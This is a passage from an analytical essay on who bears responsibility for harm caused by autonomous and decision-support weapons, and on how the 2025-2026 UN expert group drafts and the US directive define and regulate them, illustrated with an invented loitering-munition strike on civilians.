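Miller describes a weapon that, like Wood's tank hunter, sometimes mistakes civilian objects for tanks. The commander could keep it away from towns and send helicopters with human pilots to support the infantry there. If the weapon is used closer to civilians, the commander might need to mark areas where it may not fire or have a person supervise it. If the enemy might jam the link to the supervisor, the commander must be able to decide beforehand whether the weapon keeps operating or stops when the link is lost.

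The definition is useful because inspectors could check whether a weapon meets it. It also requires more control where there are more civilians. Miller excludes systems that need a person's approval, but the same approach would suit software that nominates targets for approval. A commander could ask how often the software is wrong, limit how many nominations it makes in a shift, and keep enough records to investigate a bad nomination.

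His account of criminal liability is less convincing. He says that a commander who fails to prevent a weapon's "inappropriate use of force" may be criminally liable, but doesn't say who committed the underlying crime. The definition of control can still hold, because commanders have duties to train, prevent and investigate whether or not anyone can convict them.

A more serious weakness is that the law requires only measures within a commander's power. An officer can't set a time limit on a weapon that doesn't allow one, so reducing an officer's control could also reduce what they must answer for. Miller's design requirements are meant to prevent this. But if the army buys a weapon that doesn't meet them, much of the fault lies with the officials who approved it, and a duty defined around the field commander may not cover those officials.

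Miller accepts that a commander isn't liable when a tested weapon does something unforeseeable. He compares this with a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray, and says such a failure is unforeseeable only the first time. After that, the commander has to find out what went wrong and keep it from happening again. If investigators can't explain the failure, he thinks commanders will probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

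A failure the army has seen before can still be new to a commander, however. Suppose 50 units each use a weapon 20 times a year, and it makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 uses. The army will see the mistake about once a year, but an average unit will see it only once in 50 years. Almost every failure will therefore surprise the unit's commander unless somebody passes on reports from other units. Software can also fail in new ways after each update. Miller expects a high level of command to investigate because it has the necessary experts, and that level would also have to make sure every unit learns the results.

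### Holding the organisation responsible

If the main fault lies in how an army trains people, shares information and buys weapons, it may make sense to hold the army itself responsible. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups are agents with their own goals and judgements. On their account, a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and weigh the options, and can act on its judgement. An army with intelligence staff, lawyers and a chain of command seems to meet these conditions.

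A group can reach a judgement that most of its members reject. Suppose three officers on a board must decide whether a building is a military target and whether the expected civilian harm is acceptable. They may approve a strike only if both answers are yes. The first officer answers yes to both questions. The second thinks the building is a military target but the harm is excessive, and the third thinks the harm is acceptable but doubts that the building is a military target. If the board votes on each question separately, both pass two to one and the strike goes ahead, even though two of the three officers believe it would be unlawful.

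Pettit infers from cases like this that a group can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think this inference is too hasty. The two doubtful officers could perhaps have refused to approve the strike, and whoever wrote the voting rule could have chosen another. Braham and van Hees also distinguish a responsibility void, in which no individual is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. Many military failures probably involve fragmented responsibility.

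Seumas Miller explains shared responsibility without group agents. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, a drone crew studies the video and confirms the report, the crew's commander gives the order, and the operator fires. Each person acts toward a shared aim, so each is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the killing. This account works well for a small crew but fits less easily when a programmer trained the software years earlier and has never heard of the mission. On Miller's view, the programmer can still share responsibility for a danger they knew about.

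The political theorist Toni Erskine, who writes about "institutional moral agents", treats organisations and machines differently. In *AI and the Future of IR*, she argues that present AI systems aren't moral agents that people can reasonably expect to do the right thing or to bear blame. In a talk abstract, she warns that people risk misplacing responsibility if they ignore what different kinds of agent can and can't do.

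*Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?* (Taylor 2021) applies the idea of group agency to autonomous weapons. Individuals can be responsible for what the weapons do in some cases but not all. Taylor would assign responsibility to group agents within the military-industrial complex, and also to the complex as a whole, which might close the gap left when no individual is responsible, or at least reduce the problems it causes. Blaming the whole complex is harder to justify, since ministries, armed forces and companies don't obviously make decisions as one agent. In later work on AI more generally, Taylor finds collective responsibility of limited use, because some models of it don't fit the case and others wouldn't remove the problems caused by having no individual to hold responsible.

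A common objection to holding organisations responsible is that they can't be punished as people can. An army can't go to prison, and taxpayers rather than generals usually pay its fines. Devitt mentions another objection, that organisations can't feel guilt or shame. This is awkward for anyone who agrees with Sparrow that machines can't be held responsible because they can't suffer, since an army as such doesn't suffer either. But an army is made up of people who do feel guilt and can change its rules. Seumas Miller similarly distinguishes corporations from robots because human beings partly constitute a corporation and act on its behalf.

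Members can also avoid responsibility by blaming the organisation. Thompson objects to holding *only* the organisation responsible, because this either blames all its members equally or excuses them all. Individual members still bear many of the consequences, and individual officials have to carry out the reforms. He does not object to sanctioning the organisation as well.

Thompson's solution is to make particular people responsible for the organisation's design. Investigators should first establish which failures were individual and which were structural. The government should then name people to watch for structural faults and correct them, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they don't. He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for avoiding individual blame and pointing to a general "failure of imagination". Its report didn't make clear who had failed to share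 information, or which jobs needed to change. A military could give someone the specific duty of ensuring that analysts' corrections reach the targeting database. In the case of the school in Minab, they reportedly didn't.

### The state's responsibility in law

Under the separate legal rule of state responsibility, a state is responsible for breaches of international law by its armed forces and owes reparation for them, whether or not an army is a moral agent. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons affirmed in 2022 that this includes breaches involving such weapons. A state can be responsible even if no individual has been convicted, and many breaches don't require proof that anyone intended harm.

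This makes the problem of many hands less important, because the analysts, lawyers and commanders all act for the state. The machine's involvement also matters less, because the state chose to use it. But the state must still have breached an obligation, and an honest mistake made after taking all feasible precautions may not be a breach. Other states usually have to bring any claim, and there may be no court with the power to hear it. In an article from the Future of Life Institute, the philosopher Peter Asaro says that a victim wrongly targeted by a system has "no real legal recourse". Even a state that pays full compensation doesn't have to say which of its officials was at fault.

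### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the nearest human operator for a system they barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator similarly takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Devitt expects the public to punish operators after an incident because it wants somebody to be accountable. Militaries tend to blame a few "bad apples", who kill civilians deliberately, or "mad apples", who can no longer make sound decisions. Devitt adds "cooked apples", capable soldiers whom their institution has put in an impossible position. These soldiers may stop feeling involved in their work, or suffer moral injury from taking part in something they believe was wrong.

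According to Devitt, people are blameworthy only if they understand the situation, can intervene and are free to decide. Misinformed operators therefore have the same excuse as misinformed commanders, unless they caused their own ignorance. This doesn't excuse everyone near the end of a chain of command. The air-warfare adviser on the Vincennes, for example, had the correct altitude on his console. To find out who could really influence a decision, Devitt suggests adding questions about responsibility to the interviews that researchers already use to study critical decisions.

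A rule that a named person must approve every attack could make this problem worse. If that person has six minutes and one machine-written summary to judge an attack, the rule mainly gives the military someone to blame if it goes wrong.

### Who answers for the invented strike

Suppose the munition's search area includes the road to a market town. It hits a lorry and kills six fruit pickers. Investigators find that in the manufacturer's tests, the munition had mistaken a common model of civilian lorry for its target in one encounter out of 20. The army's procurement office had the test report but never sent it to the commander, who didn't ask for it. The analysts knew that about ten lorries of this model used the road in any 40 minutes.

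If the munition encounters all ten before any real target, the chance that it attacks one of them is about 40 percent, assuming the encounters are independent. Anyone with both facts could have calculated this, but the procurement office had one and the analysts had the other. The tracing condition may fail for the same reason, unless the commander could have obtained the report by asking for it.

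| Account | Who is responsible | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson on individuals | Procurement staff, the commander, and whoever gave one lawyer 80 files | Withholding the report, not asking for it, and leaving too little time for questions |
| Sparrow | The commander, because the munition follows fixed settings | Accepting the risk that it would hit the wrong vehicle |
| Command responsibility | Probably nobody | No subordinate committed a crime |
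| Matthew Miller | The commander and senior commanders | Using the weapon without knowing its limits, and failing to train those who used it |
| Seumas Miller | Several people jointly, including designers who knew of the fault | Their parts in an attack whose danger they knew or should have known |
| Group agency | The army | Running a process that kept the two facts apart |
| State responsibility | The state | Failing to take feasible precautions, if this was a breach |
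| Moral crumple zone | The operator or the lawyer takes the blame, perhaps unfairly | Releasing the munition or clearing the file |

Most of these answers are compatible. The commander should have asked about errors, procurement staff should have sent the report, and the army should have had a procedure that didn't depend on either of them remembering. The state may also owe the families compensation. Responsibility here is fragmented, and no one's fault seems as serious as six deaths. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* discusses a similar shortfall in Britain's contaminated-blood scandal, where individual blame may not add up to the whole wrong. Blaming the army accounts for some of the remaining responsibility, provided it doesn't replace the inquiry into individuals.

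Criminal law gives the least satisfying result, since there may be no convictions even though several people were careless. Convicting the operator because it is convenient would be worse, since nothing in the operator's instructions mentioned the civilian lorry. The case against the operator would be different if the munition had sent back video and the operator had seen the fruit pickers, had time to abort and done nothing.

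If thorough tests had never revealed the confusion, the first strike might be a genuine accident, as Matthew Miller allows. The army would then have to investigate and warn every unit that uses the munition. If another brigade released one beside a similar road a month later because nobody had sent the warning, those deaths would be much harder to call an accident.

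## Whether asking about decisions avoids a boundary of autonomy

An army can warn its brigades about one faulty munition by naming it, but a rule for all munitions of that kind has to say which weapons it covers. Most proposals do this with a boundary of autonomy, a line that separates autonomous weapons from other weapons. The decision-level account is supposed to make this boundary unnecessary by applying controls to the decision to use force, whatever technology people use to reach it or carry it out. If this works, nobody has to settle whether the munition in the invented strike is autonomous, and the same rules can cover the software that nominated the targets.

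### Why the line is hard to draw

Several familiar machines are hard to place under the definition of an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention.

Phalanx is a gun that many warships carry as a last defence against missiles. In its automatic mode, it detects approaching objects with its own radar, classifies them and opens fire. A sailor switches it on and can switch it off, but doesn't approve the shots. This seems to make it an autonomous weapon, although navies have used it since the 1980s and few people want to ban it. Counting the sailor's power to stop the gun as human intervention would avoid that label, but the gun would then become autonomous whenever the sailor looked away.

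The word "target" can be ambiguous when applied to homing missiles. A pilot who fires a heat-seeking missile at an aircraft has chosen the target, and the missile only steers. Some missiles, however, start searching for a target after launch. If a pilot fires one towards four tanks and it hits the second, whether the pilot or the missile selected the target depends on whether "target" means the group or that tank.

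A loitering munition may have one mode in which an operator watches its camera and picks a vehicle, and another in which software picks the vehicle, and the two may differ only by a menu setting. If a definition of autonomous weapons depends on what a weapon can do, the munition is autonomous even when a person picks every target. If the definition depends on how people use the weapon, the same munition can change category from one flight to the next, and an inspector who finds it in a warehouse can't tell which rules apply.

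Decision-support software falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because a person approves each target. Suppose an operator glances at 80 nominated targets and approves them all, and a missile hits each one. Software that launched the missiles by itself would have hit the same 80 targets, but a boundary of autonomy would impose special rules only on that software.

A boundary of autonomy may still be useful despite these cases, just as a legal age of adulthood is useful although nobody matures overnight. The more serious objection is that the boundary has little to do with the reasons for wanting human control. It covers a gun that protects a ship on the open sea but not the hurried approval of 80 targets in a city.

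### The case for asking about decisions

Amoroso and Tamburrini show how to write rules without defining when a weapon becomes autonomous. Each of their levels of control specifies what a person must do before an attack, such as choosing the target or approving it, and the level required depends on the mission. The question is then whether the crew's decision to switch on Phalanx at a particular place and time is enough control, or whether the commander's approval of a 40-minute search is enough for the munition.

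Unlike a rule about autonomous weapons, a rule about decisions also covers decision support. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch et al., 2023) points out that a system which only sorts contacts into friendly and hostile may still lead someone further down the chain to use force. A rule about decisions can cover what that person knew about the label and how much time they had to question it.

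The account also fits the law of armed conflict, because that law gives duties to people. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, the UN expert group in Geneva, states that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". In August 2026 a British delegate similarly argued that people, not systems, exercise judgement, according to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the group's last session.

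A rule about decisions is also harder to evade than one based on a technical category. A manufacturer might keep a weapon out of the category by adding a button for someone to press. Under a rule about decisions, the button helps the manufacturer only if the person makes a real decision before pressing it.

But people also decide to use force when they fire artillery, fly crewed aircraft or shoot rifles. A rule that treated all of these alike would mostly repeat the law of armed conflict, which already requires care in every attack. To add anything, a rule has to specify what is lost when a machine does part of the work, and that requires a way to tell whether the person or the machine made the decision.

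### Making a decision and carrying it out

Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO define control entirely in terms of decisions. A moral decision is one that affects human values such as life, bodily safety, privacy or freedom. People have meaningful human control if they are able to make all the moral decisions and machines make none. They need enough time, information and awareness of the situation, so a reviewer with six minutes and a machine-written summary might not have meaningful control. Machines may carry out moral decisions that people made earlier.

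The definition allows for large organisations, where people make moral decisions throughout the chain of command. A decision to hold back or to delegate counts as a moral decision. People can decide before a problem arises or while it is happening. Deciding early gives them more time to think, but they know less about the situation. Van Diggelen and colleagues generally favour deciding as much as possible in advance and keeping a way to make late corrections.

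This definition relies on a distinction between making a decision and carrying one out, even though it doesn't mention autonomous weapons. Van Diggelen and colleagues test the distinction on three naval weapons. A guided torpedo only carries out a decision that people made before launch. An intelligent mine explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain ship, so its target is less precise. An uncrewed vessel attacks any contact that it classifies as a threat. The researchers see these weapons as lying on a spectrum and admit that the boundary is "not clearly definable". Experts have to judge whether the machine has some freedom in interpreting its orders.

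Freedom to interpret orders is very close to what people usually mean by autonomy. An expert would examine the software, the sensors and how much the orders leave open to find out whether the vessel has this freedom, and would examine the same things to determine whether it is an autonomous weapon. The definition therefore still contains a boundary of autonomy, which now depends on the meaning of "make".

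By contrast, another part of the definition forbids too much. Van Diggelen and colleagues say that keeping machines from making moral decisions rules out any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of such a decision. Read literally, this forbids software that labels contacts as hostile, and perhaps a robot that picks its own route, since the route may affect whom it meets. They can't mean this, because they explicitly allow machines to move around by themselves. They may mean only that a machine mustn't take the decision away from the person. In that case, they still need to specify how much influence is too much.

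### How specific an order has to be

The commander in the invented strike could give any of these orders:

1. Attack that lorry, the one on the screen now.
2. Attack one of the six lorries in the convoy that our drone is following.
3. Attack any lorry of this type that enters this area in the next 40 minutes.
4. Attack any vehicle in this area that threatens our troops.

Under order 1, the munition does little except steer. Under order 2, it selects the lorry, but the choice hardly matters if the commander has judged all six to be lawful targets and nobody else is nearby. Order 3 leaves open which lorries will come, who will be in them and what will be next to them. Order 4 also leaves open what counts as a threat.

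Whether an order is specific enough depends on whether someone has already judged everything that the weapon might hit under it, not on how few objects it covers. They might have judged the objects one at a time, or with a description that is good enough for the place, as order 3 might be on the closed military road. A convoy of 60 lorries that staff have identified as military is a better target than two lorries, one of which might belong to a fruit farm, because the commander doesn't know what to think about the two.

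Order 4 also has the problem that people may not have decided what counts as a threat. An engineer could program the munition to treat any vehicle as a threat if it drives towards the base at more than 50 kilometres an hour. This may be a terrible rule, but a person chose it. The engineer could instead train a classifier on thousands of vehicles that analysts have labelled as threatening or harmless. Nobody has then stated the rule the classifier applies, and perhaps nobody can.

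Two munitions could therefore receive the same order even though people had fully decided what counts as a threat for only one of them. Telling them apart requires examining how the software works, and the decision-level account was supposed to make such questions about technology unnecessary.

### When a recommendation becomes the decision

When a lawyer and a commander use decision-support software, they may not really be making the decisions they approve. This is possible even though each approval is for a specific building or lorry, which seems to avoid the problem of vague orders.

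A commander can make a decision even if a different recommendation from the software would have changed it. Advice is useful only if it can change people's minds. A commander with a different map might also have attacked somewhere else, and nobody thinks that the map made the decision.

A better test is whether a reviewer would have rejected a bad recommendation. Suppose two reviewers each approve all 80 nominations they receive. The first reviewer's nominations are all sound, but eight of the second's have errors that are obvious from the file, so the second reviewer's check adds nothing. The first reviewer may be just as inattentive, but an army could find out by planting some false files.

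The results of such a test are a matter of degree. A reviewer might catch seven of eight obvious errors but only one of eight subtle ones. No score marks the point where the decision stops being human, so anyone writing a rule that needs a minimum score has to choose one.

Even a reviewer who catches every error may only be checking whether people fit a description of a fighter that came from someone else or from the training data. Van Diggelen and colleagues demand that people make *all* the moral decisions, which usefully directs attention to whoever set the criteria.

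### The boundary that disappears and the one that returns

The decision-level account removes the boundary between two classes of hardware. It can treat Phalanx and the loitering munition differently, and it covers software that nominates targets even though that software carries no warhead. But it still needs a boundary between orders that settle what a weapon may attack and orders that leave this to the machine. For software that only makes recommendations, it needs a boundary between advising people and deciding for them.

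A supporter can accept this and reply that the new boundary can vary with the circumstances. Van Diggelen and colleagues list several that affect the moral assessment, including whether civilians are present, whether the target is human, whether the mission is defensive, and how uncertain the situation is. A fairly general order may be enough for a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea, but not for a munition near a town. Courts already apply standards like this when they decide whether someone drove carelessly without naming one speed that is careless on every road.

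This is a convincing reply for rules about the use of weapons. A commander can consider the place, the time and the target before an attack, and an investigator can do so afterwards. It is less convincing for rules about making and selling weapons, because a manufacturer doesn't know where an army will use its munitions. A ban on production has to describe the product, so it needs a technical boundary, even a rough one.

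Somebody also has to decide what each context requires. Another UN transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, covers a September 2026 meeting to prepare for a review of the treaty. Russia said there that human control is important for complying with the law, but that states should choose its forms and methods. If every army judges its own context, a flexible standard may require very little.

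### The American directive

The US Department of Defense sets its rules for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09. The edition of 25 January 2023, cited by Sari (2026), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition applies even if a supervisor can override the weapon, so Phalanx in its automatic mode seems to qualify. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Sari points out that the directive defines the operator as a person, so a human must do anything it reserves for the operator.

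Under the directive, a homing missile that locks on after launch can count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the missile will find only the targets the operator selected. The technical category therefore depends partly on what a person decided and knew.

The directive allows autonomous weapons, and the main practical consequence of classifying a weapon as autonomous is an additional review. Unless an exception applies, senior Pentagon officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. One exception is for supervised systems that protect crewed ships and staffed bases from sudden or massed attacks and fire only at objects. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

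Mistakes about the boundary do limited damage because it only triggers a senior review. Under a ban, the same mistake might outlaw a useful defence or permit a weapon that states meant to prohibit. But a programme manager who wants to avoid the review has a reason to describe a weapon as semi-autonomous. Software that only nominates targets doesn't trigger the review, since an operator still selects the target.

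### The Geneva draft of December 2025

The Geneva group of experts, the GGE on LAWS, worked on a "rolling text" that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised between sessions. The version dated 18 December 2025 defines autonomous weapons as systems that can find, choose and attack a target on their own. A system still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets, so the munition in the invented strike would still be covered even though a person chose the vehicle type, area and time.

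Having drawn this line, the draft turns to what people must do. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures by which states should ensure it:

- operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations and giving due regard to ethics
- make sure that users can anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
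- prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself
- keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and restrict it to military objects.

In this draft, the boundary of autonomy only determines which weapons the rules cover. France later supported it on these grounds, saying, according to the UN transcript, that the characterisation doesn't determine what states should prohibit or restrict. This makes a broad definition less threatening, because Phalanx could fall under the rules and remain legal. But none of the rules apply to a weapon or program outside the definition. For example, the draft asks states to reduce automation bias in autonomous weapons, but not in software that nominates targets, where people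 may be most tempted to accept whatever appears on the screen.

### A specific group of targets

The group met for the last time under its old mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. By then the draft characterisation was in paragraph 25 and had a new sentence excluding some systems because people had already determined their targets. Germany mentioned fire-and-forget weapons, which need no guidance after launch, as an example of what delegations thought the sentence might exclude.

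Much of the argument was about the position of one adjective. In den Bosch, the chair, wanted the exclusion to refer to a "specific group of targets", while Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh preferred a "group of specific targets". According to the UN transcript, Bangladesh said that the chair's wording could let a system pick individual targets from a broader category, whereas the alternative makes clear that a human has determined each one. In den Bosch had already said when he opened the session that he chose his word order deliberately, because the alternative would treat every member of the group as a separate target and make the word "group" superfluous.

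With the convoy of six lorries, it may be enough under in den Bosch's wording for staff to identify the convoy, whereas the alternative would require somebody to identify all six lorries. The delegates were discussing how specific a decision has to be, although their stated subject was the definition of a weapon.

In the same UN transcript, Ireland warned that the operator's assessment of the targets becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the farther it goes. Staff may correctly identify the convoy as military at noon, but by 12:40 two of the lorries may have unloaded and picked up refugees. Ireland therefore supported a proposal from Brazil. As Panama described it, Brazil wanted the text to refer to the moment and circumstances of the attack.

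South Africa wanted the characterisation to cover systems that can "positively identify" a target, hoping to add certainty and help with accountability. But it might do the reverse. If a weapon can't tell lorries from buses well enough to positively identify either, its owner could argue that it isn't an autonomous weapon and that the rules don't apply.

On the last day, before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch put his understanding of paragraph 25 on record. According to the United Nations transcript, he said a specific group is one that the "personnel planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack have themselves determined", such as a particular formation. On his reading, a system still counts as autonomous if people choose only a category and the system determines which objects in it to attack. He added that the paragraph is about what a system is capable of, whatever its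 designers' purpose or its main function. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on purpose and function.

On this reading, the boundary of autonomy depends on a human decision. Staff chose the F-16 pilot's compound, so bombs that steer themselves to it count as ordinary weapons. Missiles that divide up a line of tanks an operator has identified probably do too. The munition in the invented strike counts as autonomous because people chose only a type of vehicle. The reading allows those who planned the attack to determine the target, as supporters of distributed control would want. But it doesn't accept choosing only a category as enough, which brings it closer to the view that a person must judge each attack.

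Some cases remain unclear because a weapon's capabilities stay the same on every mission, but whether people have determined its target can change. For example, an operator might use a munition that can find its own targets to attack one identified convoy. In den Bosch said that the parts of the paragraph belong together, but he didn't discuss this kind of use. He also made his statement before the adoption, and a government that reads the paragraph differently may not feel bound by what he said.

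Software that nominates targets creates another difficulty. Suppose it picks out the convoy and an officer approves the nomination after six minutes. It's debatable whether the personnel have "themselves determined" the target. If a quick approval is enough, an army could argue that its munition isn't autonomous because software chose the target earlier and an officer agreed. To close this gap, the definition of an autonomous weapon would have to specify how good the officer's decision must be.

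### What the experts kept and removed

The group adopted its final report by consensus. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. A week after the adoption, In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report's elements include a requirement for control and human judgement, ways to exercise them, and measures on responsibility and accountability.

During the final week, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep paragraph 36 of the draft, which listed the components of human control and judgement. One was oversight by a "responsible chain of command", so that a human could assess compliance with the law. This requirement applies to the organisation that uses the weapon. An army with a perfectly reliable munition could still fail to meet it if nobody in the chain had the time or information to assess compliance.

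Delegations also argued about the order of the words. The December draft had "human judgement and control", but by the final session the phrase was "control and human judgment". Britain preferred the new order because states put measures of control on their systems, whereas only people exercise judgement. The African group wanted judgement to come before control and inform it. According to a UN transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Without that clarification, a state might claim that a time limit in the software was enough control.

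Turkey joined the consensus with reservations. Besides stating that control doesn't have to be constant or direct, it read part of paragraph 36 as allowing a system to act autonomously within mission parameters that a human has authorised, including to navigate or protect itself. According to the United Nations transcript, it also said that the word "must" refers only to obligations each state already has. Turkey isn't a party to the First Additional Protocol, whose Article 57 contains the duty of precaution. Two armies could therefore accept the same sentence but disagree about what it requires of them.

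The biggest deletion was the paragraph on manufacture, which In den Bosch dropped on 3 September. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, but they could keep or acquire a minimum number to train people and develop countermeasures. According to the UN transcript for 3 September, he dropped the paragraph because some delegations objected that "shall" sounds like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss, and Armenia wanted the text to cover the transfer of such systems and the risk of their diversion.

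Human Rights Watch says that, besides the cuts to ethics, predictability and reliability, the final version removed references to design and development, explainability and traceability. It also says the scope narrowed from all international law to the law of armed conflict. In the UN transcript of the preparatory meeting, In den Bosch describes the scope slightly more broadly, as the international law applicable in armed conflict.

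After these cuts, the text covers the use of weapons more than their making. A decision-level account is also strongest on use, since commanders and investigators can examine a particular attack. Rules on manufacture and design would need a firmer technical boundary than states have now. Den Bosch did not cite this problem as a reason for removing the paragraph on manufacture, but it would remain even if everyone agreed on the verb.

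### Two more years

Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules after the September session. Seventy of them were parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, more than half of its members. But the experts' report recommended that the parties decide on future work by consensus, so a majority wasn't enough. Austria told the preparatory meeting that another mandate only to discuss wouldn't settle the remaining disagreements, and asked for a mandate to negotiate.

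The Review Conference agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 on a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and lets them recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed it.

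António Guterres had wanted states to finish a treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" anyway and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC called the mandate a missed opportunity, according to A News, and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier.

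The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the new talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the law of armed conflict and which they can only regulate. The experts will begin with what in den Bosch called a "working characterization" of autonomous weapons. Their December draft already allowed for changing this characterization and excluding certain types of system.
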